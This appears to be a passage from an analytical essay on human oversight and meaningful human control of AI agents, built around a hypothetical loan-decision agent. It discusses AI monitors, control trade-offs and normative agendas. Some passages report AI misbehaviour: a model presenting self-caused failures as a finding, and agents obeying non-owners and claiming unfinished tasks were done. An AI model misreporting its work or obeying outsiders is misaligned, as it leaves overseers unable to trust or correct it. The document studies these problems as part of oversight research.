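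They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface can fix exhausting shifts or an overseer's lack of expertise. The third is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They doubt this, partly because users' needs conflict and partly because developers who train AI on people's approval may be relying on overseers who are no longer paying attention.

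They are right that people don't adapt through exposure alone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching silent defects than people who seldom did. But participants repaired 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but the result still suggests that people can quickly get better at oversight when somebody tells them what they missed.

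### When oversight helped

The lender could give this kind of feedback by showing each reviewer the errors that a later audit found in the files they had passed.

Visible failures also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is unreliable, but a lender would be unwise to expect one alarming incident to keep its staff alert for months.

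Knowledge of the work helped too. Self-described beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experts can also focus their attention better. In Faas and colleagues' grading exercise, participants preferred to look for the mistakes they expected from the AI rather than reread every answer.

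The form of the request also seems to matter. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual command, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found an error, but the figure does suggest that people engage more with a proposal when they can see its purpose. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions such as an offer to add $12 of travel insurance, blocked actions far more often than Anthropic's testers did. The comparison is rough, because Yan's sessions were short and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command. Still, the lender could replace "Approve refusal?" with "Refuse this applicant because their monthly income is £600?", shown next to the payslip.

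People can also correct a machine when they have information it lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare specialists who corrected mistaken advice from an algorithm. In the same article, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The specialists may have done better because they had other information about the families. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer could telephone an applicant who works as a nurse and ask how often they are paid.

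Laboratory results may not predict how well the lender's trained staff would perform. They know the usual mistakes, can ask colleagues, and may face consequences for carelessness, so experiments on volunteers may underestimate their performance. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had relevant experience, but they judged strangers in an invented game and never learned which of their choices were right.

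Experiments can also make overseers look better than they are. Dissanayake's participants met a defect in four of every six tasks, in one session, while researchers recorded their gaze and heart rate. The lender's agent makes a mistake in 1.5% of applications, and its overseers would have to look for these mistakes every working day. So when the lender tests its own team by planting errors in their files, it should make the errors about as rare as real ones, run the test for months, and compare the share of errors people catch in the first hour of the day with the share they catch in the last.

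## Arguments that human control of autonomous AI defeats itself

Some critics think human control of an AI agent would fail even if breaks, practice and honest feedback made the lender's overseers very good at their job. They argue that a firm's reasons for using an agent are also reasons why people cannot control it. Their arguments concern people's limited attention, their limited competence, the variety of things that can go wrong, and the question of who oversees an AI monitor.

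Such an argument might show a contradiction, in which case the lender could not have both an autonomous agent and control of it, however much money or skill it had. It might show only a trade-off, in which the lender gets more control by giving up some of what it wanted from the agent. Or it might describe a present difficulty that better tools could remove.

### Whether oversight and autonomy are incompatible

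The boldest claim is that the law requires the impossible. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found a "paradox" in the rules on oversight. They quote a concern, attributed to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), that oversight duties "may be fundamentally incompatible" with AI agents, since agents by definition act independently. Their conclusion goes further and calls this a "fundamental contradiction". They also point out that under the EU's AI Act, a more autonomous system is more likely to count as high-risk and therefore need more oversight.

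The claim depends on what "independently" means. The lender's agent acts independently in the sense that nobody approves each step. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop such a system, but it does not require them to approve each credit decision. An agent can therefore act independently in this sense and still meet the requirement. *AI governance in the agentic era*, the IAPP article by Domin that Kyrychenko and colleagues cite, gives robotic vacuums as an example of basic AI agents. Their owners can still switch them off. Domin distinguishes these from newer systems in which several agents carry out a whole workflow. Those are harder to follow, but a firm can still build in a way to stop them.

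Human control contradicts an AI system's autonomy only if the system is fully autonomous. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a scale on which a level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They define a fully autonomous system as a level 3 system with no responsible human oversight, and conclude that AI must never be fully autonomous. The loan agent works towards the lender's objectives, so the definition does not cover it.

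In *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, Passi makes the more modest claim that effective oversight of agents is "currently infeasible". Passi's reasons include the difficulty of observing what agents do and the gaps between a goal, the agent's plan and its execution of that plan. These reasons cast doubt on whether oversight works today, but leave open whether it could work later.

### Attention

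The argument from attention has three premises:

1. The lender uses the agent to save its employees' attention.
2. To control the agent, employees must check every decision.
3. Checking a decision takes as much attention as making it.

If all three are true, controlling the AI uses up everything the lender saved by delegating to it. Trade journalists already make a version of this argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the idea that people can meaningfully supervise AI one decision at a time "a comforting fiction".

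The third premise is usually too strong. An employee who needs six minutes to decide an application from scratch might check the agent's decision in three. Checking all 10,000 decisions would then take 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 people, but this is half of the 1,000 hours the lender would need without the agent.

Whether those 500 hours are worth paying for depends on whose losses the lender counts. At $30 an hour, they cost $15,000 a day. Suppose 1% of the decisions are wrong, or 100 a day, and employees spot 80% of the errors they see. Checking every decision would then prevent 80 errors a day. If each error would have cost the lender $150, the checks would save it $12,000, which is less than they cost. If the lender also counted applicants' losses, and the total came to $1,000 per error, the checks would prevent $80,000 of harm.

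The second premise is false, because the lender can check a sample. Checking a random 2% of the decisions takes 10 hours. That sample contains about two of the 100 errors, and employees catch about 1.6 of them on average. The other 98 or so reach applicants, so random sampling is nearly useless for correcting individual decisions.

Sampling is much better at measuring the error rate. On any one day, employees have about a one in five chance of finding no errors. But over 20 working days they would check 4,000 files and find about 32 errors. Since they notice only 80% of errors, this suggests about 40 errors in the 4,000 files, or 1%, with a likely range of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of files they check rather than the share of applications they check, so a lender with 100,000 applications a day could learn its error rate equally well in the same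 10 hours. Sampling also gives early warning. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, employees would find about eight errors in a day instead of one or two.

Employees can catch more errors by reading the files most likely to contain them. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are among 500 applications with a visible warning sign, such as an estimated income far below what the applicant stated.

| What employees check | Hours a day | Errors caught, out of 100 |
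|---|---|---|
| A random 200 decisions | 10 | 1.6 |
| 200 of the 500 with a warning sign | 10 | 19 |
| All 500 with a warning sign | 25 | 48 |
| All 500, and a random 200 of the others | 35 | 49 |
| Every decision | 500 | 80 |

The extra 200 random files catch less than one more error a day, but the lender needs them because employees who read only files with a warning sign learn nothing about the 40 errors that have none. They also cannot tell whether their list of warning signs is out of date.

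Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose a similar way to save attention. An AI system would decide low-risk matters such as basic customer support alone, propose decisions on moderate-risk matters under human supervision, and only assist with high-risk ones, where a person makes the final decision. This works for a firm that uses AI for many different jobs, but it does not help a lender much if every loan decision counts as high-risk, because all 10,000 would then go back to employees. The lender has to separate risky from routine cases within the same job, as the warning signs do.

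The argument from attention therefore describes a trade-off. In the example, the lender can catch 49 errors with 35 hours of work, but catching 31 more would take another 465 hours. The lender would contradict itself only if it promised that a person carefully checks every decision while budgeting for 35 hours.

### The Oversight Game

A warning sign is one way to decide which cases need a person. Another is that the agent could learn when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human overseer. At each step, an AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses to go ahead ("play") or defer ("ask"), while the human chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

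Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the agent cannot hurt the human. Each side has a value, which is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem assumes that each side's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and that neither side can affect its own private part by changing its own behaviour. So if the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, its whole gain must come from the shared part, and the human receives the same gain. The human's private part may also change, which gives

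change in human's value = change in agent's value + change in human's private part.

The remaining assumption, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the private part of the human's payoff does not fall when the agent asks less often. Under this assumption, if the switch does not hurt the agent, both terms on the right are at least zero, so the switch cannot hurt the human either.

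The proof is sound, but its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both sides the same reward, and then whatever is good for the agent is obviously good for the human. The ask-burden assumption also fails if people benefit from being asked. Mitchell and colleagues' worry about overseers losing their skills is one such case. If an interruption is worth 5 to an employee because it keeps them in practice, and the agent gains 3 by not asking, the employee ends up 2 worse off.

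Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that are nearly the same. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ at each step, the switch can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, as in one of their experiments, the limit is 400κ. Small differences between what the agent and the lender want could therefore add up over a long run, though the actual loss may be smaller than this limit.

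In that experiment, the agent crossed a grid containing lava, which had not been part of its original training. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training together, the agent and the simulated human avoided the lava completely, and intervention fell from about 50% of steps to 28%.

The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email or payments and the user's instructions leave something out. In one, the assistant has to give guests access to a smart lock without being sure who is on the guest list. Language models played both the assistant and the human. At risky steps, the assistant learned to ask 99.4% of the time and the simulated human learned to oversee 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%.

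These results suggest that an agent can learn to save human attention for the steps that need it. But a language model standing in for a human doesn't get tired or start approving everything, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. They also gave the human no way to stop an agent that chooses "play", so that they could study when an agent will defer voluntarily. The lender would be unwise to copy this, because its agent misread the nurse's payslip without detecting a problem and so would have had no reason to ask. The model also includes only an agent and an overseer, not the nurse. If their shared reward leaves out what applicants lose, more autonomy can be safe for the lender but bad for the nurse.

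### Competence

Suppose the lender uses the agent because it judges applicants better than employees do. To correct a decision, an employee has to know that a different one would be better. Someone who judges applicants less well than the agent apparently cannot know this, so employees should leave the agent's decisions alone. The pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues give this argument some support, since adding a person tended to worsen results where the AI alone did better than people alone.

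The argument doesn't account for how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but most could confirm with pencil and paper that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, an AI system may find a mathematical proof that no mathematician had thought of and write it in a formal language. A much simpler program then checks that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but they don't have to be able to find the proof.

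Some of the lender's work is like this. An employee can see that a payslip covers a week, however good the agent is at predicting defaults. An agent that outperforms employees over 10,000 decisions can still make a mistake about the nurse that any of them would notice.

Other parts of the work are harder to check. Nobody can confirm at the time of a loan decision that the applicant will repay. The lender can test the agent over many loans by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later do, but the results come too late to correct any individual decision. The lender also doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Choosing which measure of fairness to use is a moral decision, and being good at predicting defaults gives the agent no special authority to make it.

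Open-ended business work is a more demanding test. The research group Epoch AI has been giving AI models its employees' tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grading the results as it would grade a person's. In the round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, published in November. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

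The argument from competence fails at its first step for work of this kind, because people are still better than the models and can correct them. But checking the work is not easy. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader would have to suspect the experiment's setup to catch this, and someone who had never run an experiment might well accept the finding. Hong and colleagues note that a person still has to evaluate such work and fix each mistake, which uses up some of the attention the firm hoped to save.

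Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People can comfortably hand over this work because they can judge a basic chart quickly. But if models come to write better research plans than Epoch's staff, the staff may be unable to tell an excellent plan from one that only sounds convincing.

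Better tools may make more work easy to check, in which case part of the difficulty would be temporary. Where checking work takes as much skill as doing it, the trade-off gets worse as AI improves, because a firm that relies on AI's better judgement gives up some ability to correct it. The argument does not show that control is impossible, because people can limit or stop a system without being able to do its job. In Overman and Bayati's grid, the simulated human kept the agent out of the lava without knowing the route. But it had to recognise lava, and a lender that cannot recognise a harmful decision lacks that advantage.

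### Variety

The argument from variety comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and organisations. The British researcher W. Ross Ashby stated his law of requisite variety in 1956. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose *D* disturbances can occur, a regulator has *R* responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

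For example, if an agent can fail in 12 ways and its overseers have three possible repairs, at least four different outcomes remain possible, and the lender wants at most one of them. An agent with an email account and access to credit records can fail in far more than 12 ways, and each new tool adds more. Ten employees cannot have a separate response ready for every failure, so they cannot control the agent if control requires one.

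Chin and colleagues, who make requisite variety one of their conditions for being in control, add that having the responses is not enough, because what a system can do may differ from what it will do in practice. A heating system with enough power for a blizzard will still fail to keep a room warm in one if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Likewise, the lender's overseers may be able to override the agent in 20 different ways but only ever click "approve".

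Ashby's law is a mathematical result, so trying harder will not exempt the lender from it, but the lender can change the numbers that go into the law.

The number of responses the lender needs depends on its goal. A stop button is a single response that leads to the same outcome, "no decision yet", whichever of the 12 failures has occurred. This breaks the condition that each disturbance must lead to a different outcome. One response is enough if the lender only wants to prevent wrong decisions from going out and notices the failure in time, but it needs many more if it wants every applicant to have the right decision by tomorrow.

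The lender can also add responses that do not depend on an employee's quick thinking. The regulator in Ashby's law can be a whole organisation, including its software and standing rules. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which operate too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers routinely control them by working out the possible situations beforehand and building in limits.

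This method requires engineers to know the system and the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood argue that engineers cannot design controls that limit a system's failures if the context changes or nobody restricts what the system may do. They regard it as an open question whether anyone can reliably control the most advanced AI, and note that some researchers think such control is impossible in principle.

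A lender can avoid the hardest version of the problem by allowing its agent only to approve, refuse, request a document or refer the case to an employee. Such an agent cannot delete a database or promise an applicant a special rate, but it also cannot phone an employer to clear up a strange payslip, which a more flexible agent might do well. The agent needs a variety of actions too, because applicants differ, and each restriction that makes it easier to control also leaves it with fewer ways to deal with unusual applicants.

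So the argument from variety shows a trade-off between how much an agent may do and how far people can control the results. This becomes a contradiction only if a firm wants to set no limits on what the agent may do and still guarantee every outcome.

### Who oversees the monitor

Since people cannot watch every decision an AI agent makes, a firm may use another AI system to monitor it. SiliconANGLE raises this option with the question "Should AI govern AI?" But the monitor can also fail, so it seems to need its own monitor. The chain of monitors then either never ends or ends with an AI system that nobody oversees.

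If this reasoning were sound, it would also rule out control of human institutions. A company's managers answer to a board, and the board relies on outside auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created a separate board to inspect the auditors and placed it under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which answers to Congress. This chain has to stop somewhere, but people don't conclude from this that company accounts can't be controlled.

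Auditing is possible because each level has less to check than the one below. A company records millions of transactions, its auditors examine a selection of them, and inspectors examine a selection of the audits. An inspector can find out that an audit firm is careless without redoing the accounts.

The lender can supervise an AI monitor in the same way. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of the agent's 100 daily errors and misses 20. Employees can estimate its detection rate by planting known errors. They can also read 200 randomly chosen files each day from those the monitor passes, to look for kinds of error they did not think to plant. Over 20 working days, these files would contain about eight missed errors, and employees would notice six or seven. This is slow but may reveal a pattern. The chain then has two levels and ends with people whom the lender can question and replace.

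The problem would remain if the lender counted the agent and its monitor as a single system that employees oversee. The combined system would still let 20 errors through, and somebody would have to find them.

The serious weakness in using AI to monitor AI is that both may fail on the same cases. If a second monitor also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first, it reduces the 20 missed errors to four, but if it misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 20 remain. A monitor built on the same language model as the agent might misread weekly payslips in the same way. Human auditors can lack independence too. Enron's auditor earned large consulting fees from Enron, so it had a reason to be lenient.

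AI monitors still have value. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But a lender should choose a monitor that differs from the agent in both model and provider, and should test whether the two make the same mistakes. Building monitors with independent blind spots is currently difficult. Better methods may make it easier, but the lender will still have to decide how much evidence it needs before it trusts the last monitor in the chain.

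## Control through reasons and rules set in advance

Most of these difficulties arise when people try to control an agent by catching its mistakes. But an editor can control what a newspaper prints without dictating every sentence, because reporters know what the editor wants and write differently when that changes. Meaningful human control, a philosophical account of how people can stay in control of autonomous machines, rests on a similar idea.

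The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Its supporters wanted more than a person in the loop, since somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little control over an attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet, tracking and tracing.

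### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions adapt a theory of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to act on it because of the phobia. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else implanted. The theory allows that every decision has causes, which makes it easier to extend to decisions that depend partly on a machine.

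A system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change how it acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain stops a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same players. A viewer who thinks the match is live sees Federer about to win and switches off, sure that he has won. Federer then wins that year's final too. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost the real match.

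Machines can be right by luck in a similar way. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A loan agent might learn to approve applications whose payslips have the layout that large employers use. Its results could look good for months, even though it would approve a nurse with a payslip from a large hospital and refuse her on the same income if the payslip came from a small clinic. The lender can check for this by altering old applications one detail at a time. Cutting the income below what the loan requires should change the decision, but changing only the payslip's layout should not.

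The tracking test requires the system to respond to people's reasons as well as to facts. If the board decides to stop lending to people who are behind on other debts, the agent should stop too. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic engineering theories, which are mainly about the causal link between a controller and a machine. Under the tracking test, a working stop button is not enough for control, and constant supervision may not be necessary.

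Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The lender would have the same problem if the provider's engineers knew about the misread payslips and the head of credit, who answers for refusals, did not. A more senior title for the head of credit would not solve this, because the provider would still have to disclose the fault and the head of credit would still need enough training to see why it matters.

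Tracing helps identify who is responsible after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven value it more for ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to prevent one. They add that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

### Near and distant reasons

An action usually has several reasons behind it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders these reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Near reasons are simple and immediate, such as the intention to decline a particular loan application. Distant reasons, such as the aim of lending fairly, include plans, values and laws.

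A system can respond to a person's near reasons without responding to their distant ones. In 2016, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the crash killed the driver. The car responded well to near reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But it could not serve the driver's more distant aim of arriving safely, because its designers had given it no way to detect that the driver was not ready to take over and then stop at the roadside.

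Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. The lender's agent is a similar case. If it obeys an instruction to decline everyone below a certain monthly income, it follows a near reason when it refuses the nurse, but it doesn't serve the lender's aim of lending to people who can repay. An automatic check of the pay period would bring the agent closer to that aim without adding human steps.

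They also suggest two simple rules for conflicts between reasons. The system should act on a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and it should act on the nearest reason that passes this test. In one example, a driver called John wants to drive past a wreck and go home. His car takes over and pulls in so that he can help, because the legal duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home. They don't insist that cars work this way, and accept that other rules could give drivers more freedom.

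At the lender, these rules would make the agent disregard a sales manager's order to approve everyone. But a reason's distance is a poor guide to its moral worth. At a predatory lender, the distant reason may be a plan to make money from renewal fees, while an employee's wish to spare one desperate borrower is only a near reason. The agent would ignore the employee unless the law, which is more distant still, forbade the loan.

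### An agenda for the loan agent

Before an AI agent can follow distant reasons, its principal has to write them down in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. They compare this with delegation between people. A manager can set goals, leave an employee to work and assess the results, partly because the employee has absorbed the firm's habits and can ask what the manager meant. An AI agent has no such background, and a conversation may not correct its behaviour. Writing and revising the agenda is oversight in advance, which Baum and Laux distinguish from live and delayed review.

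An agenda consists of the agent's purposes, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers that make it hand a case to a person. The triggers connect the agenda to live oversight, which the agenda supplements but doesn't replace. The principal specifies the agenda, lets the agent run, inspects the results, revises the agenda, and repeats the process.

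A short agenda for the loan agent might look like this, with the last column showing what the lender adds after its first inspection.

| | First version | Added after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Lend to people who can afford to repay. Put accuracy before speed. | Nothing |
| Limits | Only approve, refuse, request a document, refer a case to an employee, or close an application if a requested document has not arrived within three days. Never lend more than four times the applicant's income. | Never close an application over a missing document if the file already proves the applicant's income. |
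| Considerations | A wrongful refusal harms the applicant even if it costs the lender nothing. | Having several employers should not make it harder to get a decision. |
| Triggers | Refer any refusal where the estimated income is less than half of what the applicant stated. | Alert the head of credit if any type of applicant has more than twice the closure rate of everyone else. |

The trigger in the first version would have caught the nurse's refusal, but other harms appear only when somebody looks at many decisions together. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, most of the declined meetings are with students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would reject this pattern.

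Suppose the lender inspects its agent's first 20 working days. In that time 200,000 people applied, of whom 20,000 had more than one employer. The agent asked 60% of this group for another payslip, compared with 10% of everyone else. In both groups, a quarter of the people it asked missed the deadline. The agent therefore closed 15% of the applications from people with more than one employer (3,000) and 2.5% of the rest (4,500). Every closure complied with the agenda. An overseer who looked at any one closure would have seen only that the applicant had not sent a payslip.

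Employees then read 200 of the 3,000 files, which took 20 hours at six minutes each. In 140 of them, bank statements already proved the applicant's income, which suggests that about 2,100 of the closures were unnecessary. Nobody at the lender had wanted to make borrowing harder for people with two jobs, but the lender had never written down that this should be avoided. Baum and colleagues regard finding such unstated commitments as one of the main purposes of inspection.

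Before releasing the revised agenda, the lender can run it on the same old files. If the agent asks for as many payslips as before, it isn't tracking the new wording, and somebody will have to change the software. Suppose the revision works, and in the next month the agent asks only 16% of people with several employers for another payslip. If a quarter of those asked still miss the deadline, the closure rate for people with several employers falls from 15% to 4%. The lender won't know for a year or more whether the extra borrowers repay as reliably as the others, so it should treat the revision as provisional.

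### What the system must allow

This cycle works only if the agent's software supports it. Baum and colleagues set three requirements for how the principal can write the agenda, check the results against it, and revise it.

First, the principal must be able to express the agenda as reasons, with room for exceptions, rather than as a closed list of rules. Second, a person must be able to inspect the results in a manageable form that shows patterns across many actions. A million separate justifications that nobody can read would not meet this requirement, even if each was correct. The lender in the example could find its pattern only because its records showed how many employers each applicant had. Third, the principal must be able to change one consideration without retraining the whole system, and quickly enough for the next inspection to test the new version.

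Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways the cycle can fail. The agenda may be incomplete, as the lender's was. The software may fail to turn the agenda into something the agent can use, the agent may not follow it, or the principal may not read the results. These failures need different fixes, and better wording would help only with an incomplete agenda.

### When lender and applicant want different things

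Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they leave open whose. They accept that an indiscriminate weapon can be under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it in an unlawful attack. By the same reasoning, a predatory lender's agent is under meaningful human control when it reliably finds people who will keep paying renewal fees. The account can explain who controls the agent, but it would take a separate argument to show that the lender's goals are acceptable.

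Veluwenkamp (2022) argues for a stricter condition, under which a system must track considerations that really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever its principal wants. The argument draws on theories of individual responsibility. People with an irresistible addiction respond to a motive, because they act on a desire, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. If machines must meet the same standard, the predatory lender's agent fails it.

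This stricter condition makes it harder to say who is responsible. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. The lender, the provider and the regulator then all have the same reason to protect a borrower from ruinous debt, so we can't tell which of them controls an agent just because it tracks that reason. Veluwenkamp prefers to solve this by letting tracing alone determine who is responsible.

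Baum and colleagues answer that reasons enter an agenda through the principal's roles. Everyone may have some reason to care about unaffordable debt, but a lender has a particular duty to check whether its own borrowers can repay. This reply is sensible, and it brings some of the applicant's interests into the agenda as part of what the lender owes. But it doesn't settle how much the lender owes. An applicant may prefer a 10% risk of default to having no loan, while the lender's cutoff is 8%, and neither number follows from the lender's role.

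The lender also writes the agenda, so applicants depend on it to describe their interests fairly. Baum and colleagues want affected people to contribute to inspections and be able to challenge the results. They acknowledge that this requires recognised standing and resources, which an agenda cannot provide. The lender could partly meet these demands by publishing its list of considerations and inviting a debt charity to its inspections.

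A further limit, which matters more for business, is that Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single person who supervises an agent. They state that it doesn't yet extend to a principal that is an institution, as nearly every firm that uses an AI agent is. At the lender, the sales director, the head of credit and the compliance officer have different roles and so would write different agendas. The lender can let one of them decide each part, but the account doesn't explain which of them should.

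### New cases and hard choices

No agenda covers every case. Suppose the lender's rule is to refuse anyone whose latest payslip is more than three months old, and somebody applies while on unpaid parental leave. Under a closed rule, the agent refuses the application. If the agenda also gives the reason for the rule, which is to establish current income, the agent could accept a letter from the employer that confirms the applicant's salary and return date. Baum and colleagues ask for reasons with exceptions to handle such cases. On their view, a new fact can defeat a previously sound rule, and even a longer list of rules could not have anticipated every such fact.

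An agent that interprets reasons is more flexible than one that applies rules, but it is less predictable and may interpret the reasons badly. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Kilov and colleagues, in which language models did well on neatly packaged moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from many others. Models have improved since then, but a loan file also contains many details that the agent must sort through. The lender would be wise to enforce its most important limits, such as the cap on loans, with separate software that the agent cannot override, and to leave interpretation for cases where a mistake is easier to correct.

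Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons often support several options without making any of them best, and gives business loans as one high-stakes example. This can happen even when everyone knows the reasons. Suppose a lender has money for one more loan, and both a bakery and a repair shop qualify. The bakery has steadier sales, but the repair shop would create more jobs. There may be no best choice, but the two loans need not be equally good either. If they were, a slightly lower interest rate on one would be enough to decide between them, and it may not be.

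This is a problem for tracking, because an agent could respond to every relevant reason and still have no basis for its choice. Kozlovski thinks the scale of near and distant reasons cannot help, since it would need a common unit for weighing them. That criticism is partly unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by closeness rather than weight. But their rules give no answer when two equally distant reasons conflict, as here. The problem also affects tracing. "The bakery has steady sales" explains why the bakery qualified, but not why the repair shop lost, so an employee who has only this explanation cannot properly justify the decision.

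Kozlovski considers having the agent flag such cases to a person, though the agent would be much less useful if such cases are common. Another solution is to adopt a more precise standard, even if others would have been just as reasonable. Lenders already do this when they set a cutoff at 8% rather than 7.9%. A human loan officer would face the same choice between the bakery and the repair shop, so the problem doesn't show that people cannot control an agent. It does mean that somebody at the lender should make the choice openly instead of leaving it to the agent's preferences.

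### Paperwork that looks like control

A firm could write an agenda, hold monthly inspections and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger and claim only that their requirements make an illusion of control easier to recognise. They also admit that running the cycle is demanding, because people need time to read the results and think about them.

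Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant suggested that setting rules can also reassure people more than it protects them. The rules in that experiment were much cruder than an agenda, so the result doesn't refute the approach. But Baum and colleagues offer no trial of their own, and their questions for future research include how people write agendas in practice and when inspectors lose vigilance.

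The lender can test whether its agenda affects decisions by deleting one consideration from a test copy and rerunning 500 old applications in which that consideration should have made a difference. If no decision changes, including it in the agenda probably has no effect. The lender can also test its inspectors by adding an artificial pattern to a month's records, such as a high closure rate in one town, and seeing whether anyone reports it.

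### Deferring what nobody can oversee

Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on their three requirements, and the agent cannot meet them, the firm should postpone using it rather than relax the requirements. They leave open whether using it anyway would break the EU's AI Act. They think today's agents probably fall short. Their main evidence is a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents to find weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

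Because of that last failure, an inspector who relies on the agent's own reports may be misled. The lender should instead take its records from the systems that send letters and payments. Other failures in the study, such as destructive commands to a computer system, are impossible for an agent that can only handle applications in the few ways its agenda lists. The study is therefore stronger evidence against agents with broad powers than against a narrow one.

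Waiting for a system that is easier to oversee also harms applicants if the lender's employees would wrongly refuse more people than the agent does. Moor made a similar point about very safe driverless cars. But to rely on this argument, the lender needs evidence that its agent does better for every type of applicant, and it can get that evidence only by inspecting the results. The lender therefore cannot easily justify an exception for an agent that fails the inspection requirement.

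The lender can also postpone part of the work. If its agent ignored the revised agenda and kept closing applications from people with several employers, its staff could take over those 1,000 applications a day while the agent still decided the other 9,000.

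## Whether someone can answer for what no one fully controlled

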